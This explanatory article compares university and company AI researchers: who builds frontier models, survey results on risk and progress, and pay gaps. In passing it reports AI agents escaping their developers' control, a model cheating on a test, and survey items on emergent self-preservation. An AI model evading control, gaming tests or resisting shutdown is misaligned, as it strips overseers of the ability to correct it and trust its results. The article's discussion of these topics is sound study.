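# How university and company researchers differ on AI capabilities, safety and research priorities

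## Who counts as academia and who as industry?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the design, building and study of computer systems that perform tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Universities and companies do most of it. Universities train the researchers and write most of the scientific papers, while companies build nearly all the leading systems and sell access to them. Researchers from both sectors argue in public about how capable these systems are, how much danger they pose and what the field should study next, and outsiders often take this for an argument between professors and companies. Whether the two sectors disagree depends partly on who counts as a member of each.

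### Basic terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, a computer feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. After trillions of words, the network is a usable model, which developers usually train further on narrower tasks.

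Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI counts any model above 10^23 FLOP as large-scale in *AI Models*, its public database of more than 3,500 models.

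Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters. Researchers who favour it rely on scaling laws, formulas they fit to the results of past training runs to predict the error of larger ones. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. When a model earns a high score by cheating on a test, that is a small alignment failure, because its developers wanted it to solve the problem.

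In peer review, the older check on scientific claims, a journal or conference sends a paper to other specialists, who look for errors and advise the editors whether to publish it. Rather than wait, AI researchers often post an unreviewed version, called a preprint, in a public repository. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, shows about 62,500 AI papers in repositories for 2024, compared with 62,000 at conferences and 124,000 in journals. Companies also announce results in blog posts and technical reports, which need no outside review.

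### Universities, companies, frontier labs and safety researchers

Neither sector has an official definition. The simplest rule is to classify researchers by their main employer. Under this rule, academic researchers are those whose main post is at a university or non-profit research institution, including doctoral students, and industry researchers are those who do AI research or engineering for any kind of company, such as a bank, chip maker or start-up.

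Industry in this sense includes far more than the companies in the news. The frontier labs are the few firms that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) found that a diverse set of companies did AI research, with Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the most important measures. The order has changed since then. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released 11 of the models that Stanford HAI lists as notable, and Meta released three.

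Staff at a frontier lab can work with models before release and may know how the company trained them. An engineer who builds fraud detection for an insurer has no such access, and in that respect is closer to a professor than to an engineer at OpenAI. Computing resources also vary within industry. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that some industry teams have resources similar to those of academics, although companies run most of the projects that need the most computing. A survey that reports one figure for "industry" may therefore reveal little about opinion inside the frontier labs.

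Safety researchers, who mainly try to prevent harm from AI systems, work in universities, frontier labs, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so they do not form a third sector. A safety researcher at Anthropic is also an industry researcher, and one at a university is also an academic. Government scientists fit neither sector, yet Stanford HAI attributes 12.4% of 2024's AI publications to government institutions, slightly more than to companies.

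### How model building moved to companies

AI once had a fairly stable division of labour, in which universities did most of the basic research. Company laboratories did some too, such as AT&T's Bell Labs, which did fundamental work on neural networks in the 1980s. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* says that a small number of firms have begun to erase this division because they have more data, computing power and skilled people.

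Besiroglu and colleagues measured the change in a set of 650 notable machine-learning models, focusing on the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period. University labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company staff built about 81%. Joint university-company teams have built about a fifth since 2012, up from less than 10% in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that these collaborations eased the shift to industry, partly by giving academics a route into company jobs.

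The main cause was cost. Training compute doubled about every six months from the early 2010s. Large clusters of chips also need specialist engineers, and a university group of one professor and a few doctoral students seldom has them, while many of the leading company groups belong to cloud-computing providers or partner with them. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of ProtT5-XXL, the largest model of its type from an academically led team at the time. Although it ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest company model.

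In *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson drew attention to the shift. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the resources needed for deep learning were pricing academics out. The three worried about the direction of research as well as its volume. In AI, an invention can be both a scientific advance and a product within a year or two. This happened with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A company that leads in products therefore also has a large influence on basic research, and work that would benefit the public without earning a profit may not get done.

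The most recent figures are even more lopsided. Companies built 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Universities and companies built five together, universities alone built one, and other organisations built two. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for more than two-fifths of the list.

Most AI publications, by contrast, come from academia. It produced 68.1% of them in 2024 and industry 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI, which excluded papers with no known affiliation. Among the hundred most-cited papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the top hundred papers for 2024, so the six must exclude papers that company staff wrote with people elsewhere. Some of the most influential company research also lists a university affiliation.

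### What makes a model "notable"

The 91.6% rests on Epoch AI's database, and on a choice about which models matter. According to Epoch AI, a model is notable if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
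- historical significance on a par with these

Epoch's staff can also add models at their discretion.

Few universities can spend a million dollars on one training run or attract a million users, so two of the tests exclude nearly all of them. The way Epoch's staff collect entries also favors companies. When a developer releases one model in several sizes, they prefer the version that used the most compute. They watch the releases of key labs and aim to add prominent models within days, while less prominent ones may take months. Purely theoretical work does not qualify, because the database covers only trained models. Epoch gives *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* as an example of a paper that does not qualify. It studied how scaling works, using small models of the kind a university can afford to train, and did not try to set a record.

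The citation test, on which academics do best, has also become stricter. Epoch's detailed criteria require 5,000 citations, while its general description of the database still gives a threshold of 1,000.

The Index figure therefore describes prominent and mostly expensive models, and Stanford HAI itself cautions that the list is selected manually and is not a census. The historical shift still holds for large models despite this limitation. Besiroglu and colleagues found the same reversal using a definition of "notable" that had no test for cost or users. Their evidence is not fully independent, because their 650 models come from an earlier version of Epoch's data and they also looked at the top of the compute range. Neither source can establish how many small models universities train or how good those models are.

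### Careers on both sides of the line

Researchers are no easier to classify than models. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Hinton spent most of his career at the University of Toronto. In 2012 he and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that identified images. The three formed a company, which Google bought in 2013, and Hinton then worked for Google part-time, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton* lists him as a vice president and engineering fellow at Google until 2023. While at Google, he also co-founded the Vector Institute, a non-profit research centre in Toronto.

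LeCun spent a year as a researcher under Hinton, then joined Bell Labs in 1988, where he developed networks that read handwritten digits (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). Banks later used the system, which at one point processed between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States. LeCun became a professor at New York University (NYU) in 2003 and kept that post when he joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to found its AI research laboratory. He has since left Meta, after its management turned towards language models that he thinks will never reason or plan as people do. The World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* lists him as both executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs and a professor at NYU.

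Richard Sutton has moved between academia and industry more often than either of them. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and has taught at the University of Alberta since 2003. The university's *U of A computing science professor & Amii fellow* records that he co-founded a DeepMind office in Edmonton in 2017 and joined the start-up Keen Technologies after DeepMind closed the office in 2023. For a time, his profile at Alberta's AI institute, Amii (*Richard S. Sutton*), listed both the professorship and the Keen job. In July 2026 he left Keen to found his own company, Oak Lab (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Sutton also has a non-profit, the Openmind Research Institute, and sees no conflict between it and the company. He told Chinese reporters that frontier research needs the resources a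 company can raise, and that some ideas need patent protection for a while even if the aim is to share them (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

The main-employer rule can classify each of these men at any given date, but it leaves out much of what they were doing. The same is true for less famous people. Companies fund some doctoral students through fellowships and hire many more as interns. A student on a Google fellowship counts as an academic, even though Google provides the money and perhaps the student's next job.

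Similar careers also do not always produce similar opinions. Hinton and LeCun worked together, won the same prize and each spent about a decade dividing his time between a university and a large technology company. Hinton left Google over the risks of AI. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the prize's three laureates who is not deeply worried.

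### Four explanations for differing views

Where academics and company researchers differ, incentives might be the cause. People may say, or come to believe, what suits those who pay them. Company researchers often hold shares and answer to an employer, while professors depend on grants and on a reputation for original or critical work. Hinton was unusually direct about this pressure when he resigned. He wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google," as CTV News' *Toronto's pioneer of artificial intelligence quits Google* quoted him. His statement is evidence about what a person feels free to say, which may differ from what the person thinks. It is also not always clear which opinion serves a researcher's financial interests. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warn that AI could be catastrophic. LeCun calls this "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly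 imagine", while other critics suspect it is a boast about the product.

Researchers may also disagree because they have different information. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models or training datasets, so insiders and outsiders may be reasoning soundly from different facts. If this is the main cause, their opinions should converge when outsiders get the same access as insiders.

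A selection effect is a difference caused by who joins, stays or answers a survey, rather than by the workplace's influence on people. Someone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive soon has more reason to apply to a frontier lab than someone who finds the idea absurd. LeCun makes a hostile version of this argument. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push," meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. LeCun heads a competing company, and Anthropic, his main target, replies that its employees hold diverse views.

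The two groups also differ in culture, meaning the habits and standards of a profession. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that a small improvement in a well-explored area is valuable to a company but offers little of the novelty that academics look for. This difference would affect what people choose to study more than what they believe about the facts. Researchers can also keep their academic outlook after leaving the university. Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, on the view that current deep learning needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas." That complaint, made in the company's launch announcement, is typical of an academic.

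These causes are hard to separate. A researcher might join a frontier lab because she already expects rapid progress, then see unreleased models, receive shares and spend her days with colleagues who think as she does. If she later answers a survey optimistically, any of the four could explain it. Telling them apart would require interviewing the same people repeatedly as they change jobs, or comparing people in different sectors who have the same access to the models.

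## Do academics and industry researchers give different answers in surveys?

Surveys reach thousands of researchers who never argue about AI in public. On most questions that allow a comparison, academics and company researchers give similar answers. Safety researchers differ from both on several questions, and the heads of frontier labs predict much faster progress than the typical expert. Few other frontier-lab staff appear in the samples, so their opinions are harder to establish.

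### Small gaps in the largest survey

The largest sample is in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London (UCL) study that analysed answers from 4,260 researchers. The UCL team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers in a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and 23% worked for companies or in the public sector.

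O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) and job losses (9% against 7%). About 2% of university researchers named damage to the environment, and almost no company researchers did. For hype and the environment, the team gives a p-value of 0.00002, which means that if the two sectors thought alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about two surveys out of 100,000. They give no p-value for jobs, and a two-point gap in a sample of this size could be chance.

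Even the gaps that are almost certainly real are small. More than nine in ten researchers in each sector named something other than hype. Company researchers named hype more often than academics did, which is surprising because complaints about hype usually come from professors. Company researchers may see more of the sales claims, or have to deal with customers who believed them, but the survey answers don't show whether either explanation is right.

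The sectors also gave similar answers about training data. Asked whether AI companies should need the original creator's explicit permission to train on text or images, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said yes, a difference that O'Donovan and colleagues do not count as significant. Similar shares in each sector thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. But company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks. Their employers' incentive to sell AI would lead one to expect that answer, but not their greater concern about hype and jobs.

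Respondents' answers differed more by their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than by whether they worked at a company or a university. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term, and 51% agreed. Among those who disagreed, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who agreed. This gap is more than twice the gap between companies and universities. Answers also differed by gender, with 8% of women naming bias in AI systems, compared with 4% of men.

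Only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their main worry. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), while 4% named problems of alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a difference between sectors on existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the question asked for only one worry. Someone who fears extinction but fears misinformation more would not be among the 3%.

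### Safety researchers stand apart

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) separated safety researchers from other respondents. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning (ML) conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). About 66% of the respondents described themselves as academic researchers, 16% as industry engineers or researchers and 9% as safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the work.

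Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table gives the mean for each group and the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the overall mean.

| Statement (shortened) | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers | Standard deviation |
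|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 | 1.31 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 | 1.17 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 1.18 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 | 1.07 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 | 1.19 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
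| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 | 1.03 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 | 1.18 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 | 1.13 |

On the third statement, academics averaged 2.40 and industry researchers 2.29, so both groups leaned towards disagreement. Safety researchers averaged 3.57. Whether these differences are meaningful depends on the size of each group, which Field does not give beside the averages.

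Judging from the rounded figures, the comparison is probably based on about 55 academics, 14 industry researchers and seven safety researchers. The career percentages fit 86 people better than 111, with 57 academics, 14 in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. This agrees with Field's remark that only 87 participants reached the final third of the survey. The possible means also depend on group size. If seven people each give a whole number from 1 to 5, their mean must be a whole number of sevenths, and 3.57 is 25/7 rounded. All nine safety means fit a group of seven, all nine industry means fit 14, and all nine academic means fit 55 but not 57.

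The standard error measures how much a gap between two group means would typically vary if one drew new samples of the same size. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people and a standard deviation s, it is

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The gap between academics and industry researchers is 0.11, with a standard error of 1.18 × √(1/55 + 1/14), or about 0.35. The gap is less than a third of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between academics and safety researchers is 1.17, with a standard error of 1.18 × √(1/55 + 1/7), or about 0.47. Safety researchers therefore differ from academics by about 2.5 standard errors, and they differ from industry researchers by 2.3. By the usual rule of thumb, a gap of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

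The other statements follow the same pattern. None of the nine gaps between academics and industry researchers exceeds 1.3 standard errors, while five of the nine between academics and safety researchers exceed two. Industry researchers disagreed more strongly than academics with the statement that safety work wastes time, which is contrary to the stereotype and one of the larger gaps between the two groups.

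With only 14 people from industry, the survey could easily miss a moderate difference. On the third statement, the data are compatible with a true gap of more than half a point in either direction. The formula also assumes random samples, and seven people drawn largely from one fellowship are not a random sample. Their answers probably exaggerate how far safety researchers as a whole differ from their colleagues.

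Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the safety literature. About 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than its name. The term refers to the argument that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). It could also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

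Field's experiment gives the explanation little support. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook author. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. But a few minutes of reading does little to make people familiar with a subject, so the result does not rule out Field's explanation.

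### Professional societies and pollsters

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were from academia and 19% from corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

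According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This figure cannot establish a difference between sectors, though commentators have often quoted it as the verdict of AI researchers and sometimes as an academic rebuke to the companies. Because 81% of the respondents worked outside corporate research, the total could be 76% whether every corporate researcher believed in scaling or every one doubted it. In Field's small sample, industry researchers rated existing methods slightly lower than academics did, which hints that the doubt was common in industry too.

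AAAI also let people choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475 respondents. The panel's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns about this kind of self-selection. Only 36% of respondents chose that topic, and about 79% of those who answered its questions disagreed that public perception of AI matches the reality. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose those questions.

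The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a report published in April 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. Professors and company researchers may have more in common with each other than either group has with the public, but these findings do not measure how far the two differ, because they only compare experts with the public.

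### A panel that compares professions

A more direct comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has made monthly forecasts about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. According to the institute's post introducing the panel, 41 of the computer scientists are professors. The others hold early-career or research posts, most of which count as academic here, so comparing the computer scientists with the industry group comes close to comparing the two sectors.

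The panelists predict quantities that someone can later check, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030 (the median forecast was 18%). In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the professional groups were small and rarely significant. They compared every pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the groups did not differ, chance alone would produce about 20. Because the same people answered all the questions, the excess of 12 is hard to interpret, but large and consistent differences between professions would have produced many more significant results.

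The experts still disagreed a great deal. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Across the questions that let people express their uncertainty, about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. Whether a panelist worked in industry did little to predict which side they would take in these disagreements.

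Heads of frontier labs disagreed with the panel much more than its professional groups disagreed with one another. They predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the experts rejected those dates. You therefore learn little about how ordinary academic and industry researchers differ by comparing a professor with a chief executive. Incentives, inside information and selection could each explain the leaders' optimism.

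### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, runs the most disputed surveys. Its 2023 survey combined academics and company staff in one sample of 2,778 people who had published at major conferences and in journals. In answer to one question, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

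Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted. O'Donovan and colleagues object to both the topic and the method. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also note that the organisation running the survey series has a particular interest in existential risk.

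Some of this criticism is fair. Asking about extinction brings it to mind, and a person without a settled opinion may write down a small round number such as 5% to acknowledge the possibility. But respondents who found the idea absurd could have entered zero, so the wording cannot have forced half of them to give 5% or more. Governments also need some estimate of how likely a disaster is, even if the people best placed to give one are guessing. The refusal to take part may be the more serious problem. If sceptics like Dietterich stay away because they dislike the questions, the results will overstate concern among AI researchers in general.

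AI Impacts found that wording had a large effect on its own survey results. In 2023 it asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. In the combined forecasts, the chance reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people think of a job as more than its tasks, or find it harder to picture a world without jobs than a very capable machine.

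Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes. That gap is far larger than any difference between professors and company researchers in these surveys.

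LEAP's first round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. Murphy and colleagues at first mistakenly reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Predicting that a party will win 23% of the vote is different from giving it a 23% chance of winning the election. The forum writer titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and corrected its description of the result.

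The conditions in a question can matter as much as its wording. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts who agree about the danger in each scenario could therefore give very different overall answers because they disagree about the speed of progress.

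The best-known survey results about risk can be reconciled. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk, AI Impacts found that half put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and Field found that 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. One person could belong to all three groups or to only the last two. Labels such as "optimist" and "doomer" do not fit many researchers well. A survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, twice the share among the public.

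A comparison between sectors is reliable only when both groups answered the same question at about the same time. Comparing the AAAI figure with a lab director's forecast, or the UCL result with a survey of safety researchers, does not show whether a difference comes from the employer or the question.

### Who is missing from the samples

Most researchers invited to these surveys did not respond. The UCL team's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people in the final analysis are 4.3% of those invited. The rate was 8% for Bao and colleagues, about 10% for Field, and about 14% for AI Impacts, based on 2,778 respondents from 20,000 invitations. A large sample does not rule out differences between people who respond and people who don't. With 4,260 answers, random error on a percentage is at most about 1.5 points either way, but that calculation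 assumes the two groups are similar. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection, and Field points out that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond.

Low response rates bias a comparison between sectors only if they skew the samples differently, which could well happen. A professor may answer freely, while an employee of a company that expects to go public or has a strict policy on talking to outsiders may ignore the invitation. The company researchers who do respond may then be those who risk the least by answering.

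Frontier-lab staff are also scarce because survey researchers usually find participants through published papers. Companies produce only about a tenth of these papers, and the frontier labs are just a few of those companies. The UCL survey groups all firms together, and the AAAI survey had only about 90 respondents from corporate research of any kind. Field's survey had 14 people from industry, too few to draw conclusions about frontier labs even if one or two worked there.

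LEAP deliberately sought out such people, but only 20 of its 76 industry experts (26%) work for one of five leading companies, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts Meta and the chip maker Nvidia among the five, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The industry median could therefore look fairly ordinary even if the frontier-lab members held unusual opinions. If all 20 expected faster progress than each of the other 56, the median would still fall among the answers of those 56, about two-thirds of the way up from the slowest forecast.

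An older survey shows that lab staff will take part when researchers approach them individually. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) invited 92 leading experts from AGI labs, academia and civil society, and 51 replied, a response rate of 55% that is several times higher than in the mass surveys. On average, participants agreed with all 50 proposals for what labs should do, and 98% agreed that labs should take measures such as risk assessments before releasing a model. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and people who agree to help write best practices for AI safety probably care about it already, so the survey is better evidence that common ground existed than of how many lab employees shared it.

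More recently, researchers have interviewed staff at frontier labs and universities about automated AI research. Interviews can reveal the reasons for people's views, which a rating from 1 to 5 leaves out, but their samples are far too small to estimate how common a view is across a whole sector.

### How quickly the answers age

Most of these answers are at least two years old, as AI Impacts collected its responses in 2023 and the UCL team in the summer of 2024. Since then, forecasts have generally moved towards faster progress. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the same trend and warns that framing, selection and anchoring (the pull of whatever number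 a person sees first) affect expert surveys.

Comparing different surveys can exaggerate or hide such a trend, because each defines advanced AI differently. The review cites Müller and Bostrom, who reported in 2016 that experts saw a roughly 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. Ten years later, LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The similar dates could hide a change in expectations, because LEAP used a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

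LEAP avoids this difficulty by asking the same people the same question again. In its first round, in summer 2025, panelists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. They answered again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the average among experts who took part both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. These are noticeable changes for nine months, although most individuals moved by less than one level.

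The same round included a question about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, AI had made more than four-fifths of the progress that experts expected by the end of the year.

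Results about capabilities are the most likely to be out of date. AAAI's respondents judged the "current approaches" of 2024 and early 2025, and that phrase would now refer to much stronger systems. Opinions about consent for training data, or about who understands the risks, depend less on the latest model and may have changed more slowly.

A general shift towards expecting faster progress did not necessarily open a gap between the sectors, since academics and company researchers may have changed their views in similar ways. The institute's summaries of the 2026 rounds put all the experts in one group, so they do not show whether the close agreement between computer scientists and industry in 2025 has lasted.

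## How do pay and careers shape what researchers say?

Frontier-lab staff have the most money at stake in AI's success, so one might suspect that it influences what they say, but opinion surveys seldom reach them. Economists have recently measured how much more companies pay than universities, who leaves the universities and how their output changes afterwards. These data do not cover opinions, and the evidence on opinions comes mostly from individual cases, especially people who resigned from the labs and explained why.

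### What each career rewards

University researchers advance by publishing papers, which help them win grants to pay for students and equipment. A good record of papers and grants leads to tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious reasons. Tenured professors can criticise a powerful company at little risk to their jobs, and an accurate criticism brings them citations and calls from journalists.

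Company researchers usually earn more than university researchers, and many also receive shares or options to buy them. These typically vest (become the employee's property) over several years, so anyone who leaves early loses whatever has not yet vested. Company researchers' promotion tends to depend on whether their work improves a product. Frontier-lab staff also lose access to unreleased models as soon as they leave.

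If an engineer's shares gain value when investors expect rapid AI progress, she has a reason to expect it too. She also has a reason to play down harms that might lead to regulation, and to keep quiet about her employer's mistakes even if she talks freely about AI in general.

Academics have an incentive to doubt claims about what AI can do. Finding a task that a released model fails takes few resources and makes a better paper than confirming that the model works as advertised. A professor who has spent twenty years on other methods would lose standing if scaling turned out to be enough. Doubt also carries little risk for tenured professors, who keep their jobs even if a model solves a problem they called out of reach.

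But some academic incentives work the other way. Grant applications do better when the topic seems urgent, which encourages large claims about AI's powers or dangers. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Google may hesitate to publish an attack on Google's models. With so many incentives, people can find a selfish motive for almost any opinion after hearing it, so the motive alone is weak evidence of insincerity.

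### Pay and job moves in US Census records

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed pay figures. It links scientific papers to US Census Bureau records of where their authors worked and what they earned, and follows 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. It counts anyone whose best-paid job was at a university or college as an academic. The share of the 42,000 researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

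In 2001, a researcher at the threshold of the top 1% earned $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. By 2021, those figures had reached $1.94 million and $392,000. The gap grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the gap among scientists in all fields grew by 75%.

Few researchers earn anything close to the headline figure. From 2011 to 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in academia. The academic averages are lower than a professor's salary because they include doctoral students and part-time teachers. A typical company researcher therefore has a much smaller financial stake than the headline figure suggests.

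For top researchers, however, the records understate pay. They leave out unexercised stock options and any profit on shares, and they end before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for top researchers in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Younger academics are the most likely to leave for industry. The share of AI academics under 40 who moved each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, and about 70% of movers of all ages stayed in industry over the next five years. After 2017, the increase in moves by young researchers was to firms with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years in business. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, which suited companies that already had large datasets and many chips. Part of the increase may come from the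 20-year cutoff, because Google, founded in 1998, reached it in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count in this group.

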